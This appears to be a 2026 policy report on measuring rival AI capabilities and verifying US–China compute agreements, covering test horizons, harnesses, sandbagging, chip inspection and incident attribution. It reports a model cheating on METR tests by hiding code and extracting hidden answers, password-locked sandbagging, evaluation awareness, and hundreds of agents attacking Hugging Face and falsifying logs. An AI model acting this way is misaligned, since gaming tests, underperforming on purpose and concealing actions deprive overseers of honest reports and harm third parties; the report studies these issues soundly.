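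A model's ability depends partly on its tools and inference compute, so improving either can raise its results without any new training. With the same weights, a model can answer a question immediately, or spend hours on it while searching the web, running programs and correcting mistakes.

Testers have to draw out a model's abilities, which researchers call "elicitation", by trying different instructions, tools and numbers of attempts. If the model succeeds at a task without cheating, it has the ability, but if it fails, the testers may have elicited it badly. A test therefore gives better evidence of what a model can do than of what it cannot.

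| | Warships and missile launchers | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What is counted | Tons, gun calibre, launchers | Scores on tests |
| How stable the count is | Changes over years | Can change in a day with new tools or settings |
| Whether it can be hidden | Hard to hide from satellites and other observers | Easy to hide if the developer uses the model only internally |
| Whether it can be copied | Only by building another | In hours, given the weights and enough chips |

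Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could limit the visible features of AI-enabled weapons, such as size, weight and payload. That could work for a drone, but a general-purpose model has no such features apart from the computing power behind it, which is only a rough proxy for ability.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or more than 270

The best-known measure of AI progress is the "50 per cent time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Testers first time skilled people on many tasks, then have the model attempt the same ones. Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so they fit a curve of roughly this form:

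P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how quickly success declines. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the time horizon.

The longest tasks strongly affect the result. In an invented example, a test has ten 16-hour tasks and *b* is 1. The formula gives a horizon of 24 hours if the model completes six of them and 144 hours if it completes nine. A real calculation also uses shorter tasks, but the estimate still becomes unstable once a model completes most of the longest ones.

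METR (2026), the American non-profit that developed the measure, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In some tasks, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the tests used to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

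METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

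The highest estimate of Sol's time horizon, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals roughly 18 months of progress, more than twice the average gap between American and Chinese models. The choice of estimate also affects which company leads. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

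A business that wants software written to its instructions has reason to count cheating as failure. A government worried about cyberattacks might care more about the model's skill at getting into hidden files. But finding an answer in a hidden file does not show that the model could have worked it out, so the 270-hour figure probably overstates Sol's ability to do long tasks.

METR instead relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. From these it concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. METR also had access to the model's reasoning and to reports of incidents inside OpenAI, which a rival government would not normally have.

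The figures are uncertain even without cheating. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Models kept improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check. But when METR asked them to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

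### GPT-6 Astra: 63 per cent or almost 100

The software around a model, called a "harness", can affect its test score as much as the marking does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Its maker, the ARC Prize foundation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026.

The same model can score very differently depending on the harness, the software that connects it to a test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved a best score of 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses features OpenAI designed for it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface and lets it keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and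 condenses the history when it gets too long. The higher score cost about $19,000 to achieve, compared with $26,000 for the lower one. Even with the setting for extra reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's features.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

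Both of Astra's scores are valid. Its 62.7 per cent on the standard harness gives a fairer comparison between developers, while its 99.9 per cent on the other harness is closer to what customers can get from the model. Many reports mistakenly compare the 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra still improves greatly on Sol, with 62.7 per cent against 7.8.

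An intelligence agency could make a more serious mistake if it stole a rival's weights and ran them in its own software. It might measure the equivalent of 62.7 per cent when the rival was getting 99.9 per cent. The rival could also improve its software after the test without any new training.

A test score may not show how large a lead is. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no scale on which each unit means the same improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. A difference of a few points could reflect a minor refinement or an ability that changes what the model can be used for.

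### A possible equivalent of tonnage

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recommends comparing models by how well they predict text they have not seen before, a measure that depends less on particular tasks. This measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower scores are better, and distillation training reduces this same error.

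OpenAI's Pachocki reports a log perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

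Like tonnage, log-perplexity gives a single number, and it does not run out of hard questions. But it mainly measures the first stage of training. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although OpenAI had greatly improved its models by training them to reason. Log-perplexity did not capture those improvements, much as SALT's count of launchers did not capture the extra warheads.

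Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. OpenAI used text from its own internal code, which it would not want to give a competitor. A shared test would need text that no developer had trained on, and a company that secretly trained on the test could get a better score without building a better model.

### Models that recognise a test

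Testing relies on a model behaving much the same in a test as in normal use. This becomes doubtful if the model can detect when it is being tested, an ability called "evaluation awareness".

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 AI models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered questions such as whether the user had a real problem or was checking the model's abilities. A model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The models scored between 76 and 89 per cent, and the newest model from each of the three companies that kept their weights private did better than its predecessors.

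The researchers asked the models directly, so the experiment does not show how often a model notices a test unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator refused to judge whether a frontier model was safe because the model so often mentioned being tested.

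The main worry in measuring capability is "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. A model might do this without instructions, or its developer might train it to. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2025) demonstrated the second possibility by training models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. An inspector without the password would have underestimated what the developer could do with the model.

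Testers have some ways to look for sandbagging. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and judged that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). But this method requires the developer to share the model's reasoning, and a developer that wanted to deceive an inspector could refuse or provide a different version of the model.

### Reasons to look weaker or stronger

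A country under chip controls could gain by looking weak. If its models seemed far behind, the other side would have less reason to tighten the controls or search for hidden data centres. A state planning to break out of a mutual limit would have the strongest reason to hide its progress. It could release an ordinary model and keep a better one for its own use, without sandbagging (making a model deliberately underperform on tests).

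A restricted country can also benefit from looking strong. If its models seem to be catching up, its government can argue that the restrictions have failed and should end, and its companies may attract customers and investors. The Next Web reports that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean repeating a test under different conditions until the score improves. If scores on repeated runs had a standard deviation of two points, a company that ran the test ten times and published only the best score would gain about three points on average.

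Outsiders can expose an inflated score by testing the model once it is on sale. They have more trouble showing that a model is more capable than its scores suggest, because the developer can always say that it was not good enough to do better.

Openness would help, but even an honest developer may have secrets to protect, just as a state that admits arms inspectors may. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR investigate how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

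### Misjudged leads and deterrence

Governments made large mistakes even about weapons they could eventually count. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Washington then overestimated the Soviet long-range missile force. Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass production, American analysts predicted hundreds of missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap". By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped bring the American estimate down to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly out of fear of a gap.

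Satellites could correct the missile estimate because launchers were visible, but no photograph could show whether GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11 hours or 270 hours. A rival that wrongly believed the higher figure might restrict exports, steal the weights or start a crash programme in response to a lead that hardly existed. If it wrongly believed the lower figure, it might do nothing until the leader was too far ahead.

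Reducing false alarms about a rival's AI makes missed threats more likely, and vice versa. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 20 of a rival's new models gives it a dangerous lead. A test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 20 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 models, it would raise 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so a government that acted on every alarm would be wrong more than four times in five. A stricter test might flag 40 per cent of the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the others. It would raise only about 48 false alarms but miss 30 of the 50 dangerous models.

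Errors in measuring a rival's AI capability weaken deterrence in two ways. A state that misreads a test may punish a rival that is holding back, which gives the rival less reason to hold back. A state that races secretly may expect its rival to notice too late. The uncertainty could also make leaders more careful, since they cannot be sure that an advantage is large enough to use. But a government that sees AI as decisive may assume the worst about its rival's capability, as the security dilemma would predict.

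### Whether trends are more reliable

Much of this uncertainty is about single scores, and analysts can reduce it by following many tests over several years. If 16 tests have independent errors of the same size, the error in their average is only a quarter as large. Changing the harness on one puzzle benchmark would then have little effect on the average. Forecasts based on trends have also been reasonably accurate, and METR relied partly on a trend when its measurement of Sol broke down.

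Averaging test results does not remove errors that the tests share. Most tests use well-defined tasks with answers that a program can check, because these are the easiest to mark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the resulting trends greatly overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. OpenAI's records of its own research also suggest that the tests overstate the level of ability. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Progress was quick, but a success rate near one half implies a time horizon of about two to four hours, well below even the lowest estimate for Sol. Results also varied widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

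A trend in AI models' scores is a better guide to the pace of public progress than to the size of a particular lead. It is least useful for detecting a secret breakout, because an unreleased model adds no scores to the trend, and an analyst who expects steady progress may dismiss early signs of a sudden jump as a faulty measurement.

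## Verifying a limit on training runs and finding who broke it

If a rival's models are too hard to measure, a government can try to watch the chips that train them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through an agreement based on this approach. The United States and China could both keep training models, but each would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it.

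Such an agreement gives each side warning of what the other is doing. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers it weaker than a cap on capability but still useful. It appeals mainly to governments that expect any small lead to be temporary. A leading government that expects its advantage to become permanent has little reason to announce its plans, and Daley does not claim that inspectors could persuade it to.

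### What inspectors would check

In Daley's scheme, national laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint technical body would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask to visit a site when it found a discrepancy. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

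Verifying a limit on training runs depends on an inventory of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, and there may be no single giant building to find because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart are less confident than Katzke and Futerman that intelligence services would spot a hidden project from outside.

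Inspectors would have to count chips very accurately. The Institute for Progress expected China to have 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If inspectors missed 1 per cent of them, those 46,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about two and a half months. This assumes that each chip sustained 340 trillion operations a second, the average for DeepSeek's chips when training V3. Estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by far more than 46,000.

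New chips are therefore easier to track than those already sold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity data and short-notice inspections. Owners of smuggled chips would have a reason not to report them, so an agreement would probably have to promise not to punish anyone for declaring one.

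Electricity use can help detect only large sites. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A cluster of 46,000 would need more than 60 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company, but 16 chips would need only about as much as a few electric cars charging at home.

Knowing where the chips are does not reveal how they are being used. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator logs the work its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. If the limit is 10²⁴ operations, a run of that size takes about 820,000 chip-hours at DeepSeek's speed. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, so its operator must account for all but 11 per cent of them. With 100,000 chips, the operator must account for all but about 1 per cent. Unexplained hours from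 several sites or months could also add up to a forbidden run.

The log may be false, so inspectors would repeat a random sample of the work and compare the results. If they check 1 per cent of entries and a hidden run needs 300 false ones, they have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one. If the run needs only 20, their chance is 18 per cent. Inspectors would also need the code and data to repeat the work. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose doing it in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak, but admit that this is a lot to ask.

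A cruder check is to slow the connections between groups of chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large sets of corrections to the weights, whereas a model answering questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still serve customers but would add little to a large training run, and inspectors would not need to see its code. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the H800 chip's slower connections, but that limit was far milder than this one.

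### What is ready and what is not

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Possible now, with access to the sites | Misses chips that nobody declared |
| Interviews and rewards for whistleblowers | Possible now, with precedents elsewhere | Witnesses must be willing and safe to talk |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Inspectors must keep watching the hardware |
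| Secure processors that check a chip's work | One version could take under two years to design and test | A state may find a way to tamper with them |
| Chips that report their own location | Needs new or modified chips with better security | Whoever extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Repeating a sample of logged work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Could leak the work being checked |

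These judgements come mainly from Scher and Thiergart, who wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed still needed years of research. Location reporting works by timing a chip's reply to a server's signal. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres away. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who copied the key could reply from somewhere else.

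Physical access can replace much of the missing technology. The 2025 draft agreement would first station inspectors permanently at the data centres, then relax this as chips gained reliable built-in monitoring. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, wrote the draft, and Scher and Thiergart's later collaborators also work there. They have a reason to present verification as feasible, although they are frank about how little of it exists. They also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement.

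Older methods, such as encouraging whistleblowers, may do more than new chips to expose violations. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 methods and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding covert projects. The US financial regulator pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering asylum to informants' families as well. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice. No member has ever used it, so a right to inspect may have little effect when using it means accusing another government of cheating.

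### How small a project could go unseen

Much of the research behind a frontier training run uses far less computing power than the run itself. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett which found that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

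This does not mean that eight chips could train a frontier model. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and several of the most important innovations help more at some scales than at others. A secret laboratory would eventually need to run a large experiment to learn whether its ideas worked at scale, and would then be easier to detect. It would also need skilled people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are worth monitoring, though the estimates range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included.

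The draft agreement forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At DeepSeek's speed, 16 such chips would take almost six years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the draft bans training altogether. The cap would stop a large run but still allow many of the experiments in Barnett's study, so the draft also restricts research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort spent on frontier research to 1–10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

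Under Daley's agreement, both countries could legally keep researching ways to train better models with less computing, and each success would make the threshold that triggers a declaration less effective.

### Why a fixed threshold ages

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years. The table applies this to a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today. The last column shows how long 16 H100s would take to train an equivalent model two years from now.

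| Yearly fall | Fraction needed after two years | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1/9 | 1.1 × 10²³ | About 8 months |
| 6 times | 1/36 | 2.8 × 10²² | About 2 months |
| 16 times | 1/256 | 3.9 × 10²¹ | About 8 days |

The slowest rate has the best support. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), an Epoch AI study, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. The 95 per cent interval was five to 14 months, or a yearly fall of 1.8 to 5.3 times. A sixfold yearly fall is slightly outside that range, and a sixteenfold fall is far outside it. This report uses both as scenarios, and neither has its own error range.

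The faster rates are worth considering because the study's data ended in 2023, before developers began training models to reason, and because it measured how well models predicted text, which misses much of the later improvement. A developer that is catching up can also copy published methods and learn from stronger models' answers. But some savings appear only in large training runs, so a small hidden project might gain less than any of these rates implies.

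The draft agreement has a second threshold of 10²² operations, above which developers need approval and monitoring. A model at the edge of the ban could fall below this threshold too within two years at the sixteenfold rate, or in a little over four years at the threefold rate. A model like DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would drop below the ban in about six months at the sixteenfold rate and 15 months at the threefold rate.

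Governments could lower the thresholds every year as training becomes more efficient, and the draft allows for changes. But a lower threshold would cover more universities and small companies, whose work inspectors would then have to examine. Governments would also have to agree on how fast efficiency is improving, when each side has an interest in a different answer. Basing the limit on capability tests would remove the need to track efficiency, but those tests have large errors. A limit on training also doesn't cover what a finished model gains from using more compute at inference. Daley therefore defends training compute as a useful warning sign for the near term and expects that governments will have to replace it.

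### What monitoring gives away

The inspecting side learns more from each of these checks than whether the host is keeping the rules. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists whose work Daley summarises, use this to explain why arms control is so rare. A state will not trust a limit unless it can see enough to detect cheating, but what it sees may help it win a later war. Sometimes no level of access is both high enough for the inspecting side and low enough for the host, so they cannot agree even if both would have honoured the limit.

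Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why inspection is a bigger problem for some technologies than for others. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and a close look exposes more that has nothing to do with the agreement when the two share facilities. Missile silos were distinctive and stood apart from civilian industry, but fermenters for germ weapons look like those in a brewery or a vaccine factory, which may be full of trade secrets. Disputes over commercial secrecy helped to defeat attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, though Daley notes that disputes over biodefence and export controls did too.

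A large AI data centre is easy to spot, but it is hard to tell what it is used for, because the same chips may serve shoppers, intelligence analysts and a weapons programme. To confirm that a training run stayed below the threshold, inspectors may want to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected and when they are in use. From this they could also work out how fast a country can mobilise its computing in a crisis, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

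Daley's answer is "filterability", meaning that the inspected side should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and that the system should reveal as little as possible beyond compliance. In a somewhat similar way, inspectors used a neutron detector to distinguish permitted Soviet missiles from banned ones without taking them apart. Researchers have tested ways to measure and reduce information leaks in six narrow AI verification tasks. Daley himself says it remains conjecture whether the same can be done for a whole agreement, against a determined state.

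He also fears a vicious circle in which a government worried about espionage provides less data, leaving its rival less certain and prompting demands for more access. Better AI makes this worse because it can extract more secrets from the same data, including data stored years earlier. His argument about incentives is persuasive, but the record of arms control is more mixed. American and Soviet negotiators went from verifying with satellites alone in 1972 to accepting inspections on each other's soil by the late 1980s. Trust, or at least tolerance, can also grow, although in that case it took more than a decade.

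### Three inspections or seven

Even with perfect instruments, governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. It had earlier asked for as many as 20 inspections a year and now asked for seven, but Khrushchev offered three. They never agreed on a number or on the procedures, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

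The science could settle little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that instruments record 50 suspicious tremors a year, one of which is a secret test. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 14 per cent chance with seven. If other intelligence narrowed the list to ten, their chances would be 30 and 70 per cent. Seismologists can calculate these percentages, but they cannot decide whether a 30 per cent risk of discovery would deter Moscow or whether a 70 per cent chance should satisfy the US Senate.

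Politicians could also exploit the doubt. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of a dispute over whether a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheat, while supporters stressed how hard cheating would be.

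Negotiators of a compute threshold would face the same argument. They would have to agree on how large a hidden run inspectors must be able to find, how reliably and how soon, and an opponent could always think of a smaller or better-hidden run. Daley suggests that before their governments take firm positions, scientists from both countries test the methods together, using agreed assumptions and publishing ranges of uncertainty. Scientists did something similar for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades, and the table above suggests how much a compute threshold would have weakened by then.

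### When nobody gave the order

After inspectors find a violation, they still have to determine who is responsible for it. Suppose they discover an undeclared training run in Malaysia. A local company may own the chips, and its customer may be a subsidiary of a Chinese developer whose managers never told the Chinese government about the run. An agreement could simplify this by making each government responsible for its companies' training runs wherever they take place, much as the American rule on rented chips covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms. The Chinese government would then be responsible for the run even if it had not known about it.

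When AI agents carry out an act, there may be no manager who ordered it. Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report. Nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to try to conceal what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which cites Reuters. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test they were taking was scored. Neither OpenAI nor the US government had told them to attack the company.

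OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to reach its finding, even though it had the agents' records and an American victim with every reason to cooperate. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to choose a response with far less information. They would probably have traced the attack to an American company before anyone in America could explain it.

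A government's denial that it ordered an attack is weak evidence, since a guilty government would deny it too. The response of the company operating the agents is better evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing initially sees a 20 per cent chance that Washington ordered the attack. The company then stops its agents, keeps the logs and shares them with the victim. If it would do this 70 per cent of the time after an accident but only 10 per cent after an ordered attack, Beijing's estimate should fall to between 3 and 4 per cent. The logs would need protection against tampering by both the agents and the company.

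Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a private party's conduct counts as the state's own if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. An attack that nobody ordered would normally not count as the state's. But states also have a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm another state, and a government that learned of runaway agents and did nothing could breach that duty.

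If agents attack without orders, their operator has probably lost control of them, and it may happen again. The injured state can reasonably demand that the operator stop them, share the evidence and pay for the damage. Retaliating against the other government makes sense only if that government refuses to help or the attacks continue. Excusing every accident would be dangerous, because a state could order an attack and blame its agents. Sabotage is even harder to tell from an accident when the target is a rival's AI project. Holding operators liable would at least give them a reason to prevent accidents, whereas the threat of punishment cannot deter the agents themselves.

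### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments began discussing such incidents in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and kept chip controls out of it. China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

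After Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". In November, Bessent said he hoped to build the channel with China and exchange standards for testing large models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had set the next round for 27 November.

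Neither government has agreed to declare a training run, report its chip count to the other or admit an inspector. Daley's scheme would give warning before a model exists, whereas an incident channel gives warning after something has gone wrong. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. He said America is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent has said that American laboratories need to keep their lead, so Washington currently looks like the leader that Daley expects to refuse monitoring.

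The presidents may have reached another understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and to allow no major military action without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

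The new understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring it would be harder than checking a training limit. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't tell from outside whether an officer studied an air strike's target for an hour or approved a machine's choice in a second.

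The incident channel is the more practical of the two, but it also lacks detail. Public statements do not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thinks unauthorised access by an AI agent is a likely trigger.

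Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents to it. In July, Washington could not have told Beijing whose agents had attacked Hugging Face until OpenAI had worked it out. Washington could have said earlier that it had ordered no attack and was investigating, and the channel would be useful for such a message if Beijing had some reason to believe it.

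## How long a pause leaves time to answer a secret advance

If the United States and China agreed to pause frontier AI and admit inspectors, each would still need time to respond after discovering that the other had cheated. The AI Futures Project, an American group that publishes AI forecasts, proposed such a pause, called Plan A, in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* recommends the plan but does not predict that it will happen. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

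Under the terms summarised in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They stop frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters.

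In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that the plan's authors give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening and a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy needs. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, accepts the agreement for the sake of argument and asks how long each country would have to answer a secret advance by the other.

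### Catching up with a leader that stops

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. AI Futures puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks catching up would take about a year, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and China would have less and less to copy once the United States stopped.

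Gan turns this idea into an equation for the follower's progress:

dB/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(B)/φ(0) + δ · (F − B)

*F* is the leader's capability and *B* is the follower's, on a scale from 0, for AI that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed *a*, grows at rate γ as the follower gets more chips, and speeds up as better models help with the work. The ratio φ(B)/φ(0) measures this speedup. The second term is what the follower learns from the leader. This learning closes a share δ of the gap each month, so the term falls to zero when the follower catches up.

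In a simpler version, the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, and the lead still lasts longer than the follower's initial progress suggests. If the gap is 100 points when the leader stops and the follower starts closing it at 16.7 points a month, it would catch up in six months at that speed. But only 3.4 of those points come from its own research. The other 13.3 come from learning, which slows as the gap shrinks. After six months, the follower is still 31 points behind and gaining only 7.5 a month. It catches up after 12 months. In general, the catch-up time is ln(1 + δG/a)/δ, where *G* is the gap when the leader stops, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* is the fraction of the remaining gap that learning closes per month.

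Gan took the 12 months from AI Futures as an input to the model and worked backwards to find how much of the follower's initial progress must come from learning from the leader if the follower starts six months behind. That share is 81 per cent. With a lead of four months the simple formula gives 94 per cent, and with eight months 58 per cent. Nobody has measured this share, and the dispute over distillation shows how uncertain it is. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would catch up in six months, which is Scher and colleagues' estimate.

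If learning matters as much as Gan infers, limiting it could delay the follower more than limiting chips would. Halving the rate at which the follower learns lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of its research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens it only to 13.3. Gan does not estimate the cost or feasibility of either step.

### When only one country slows down

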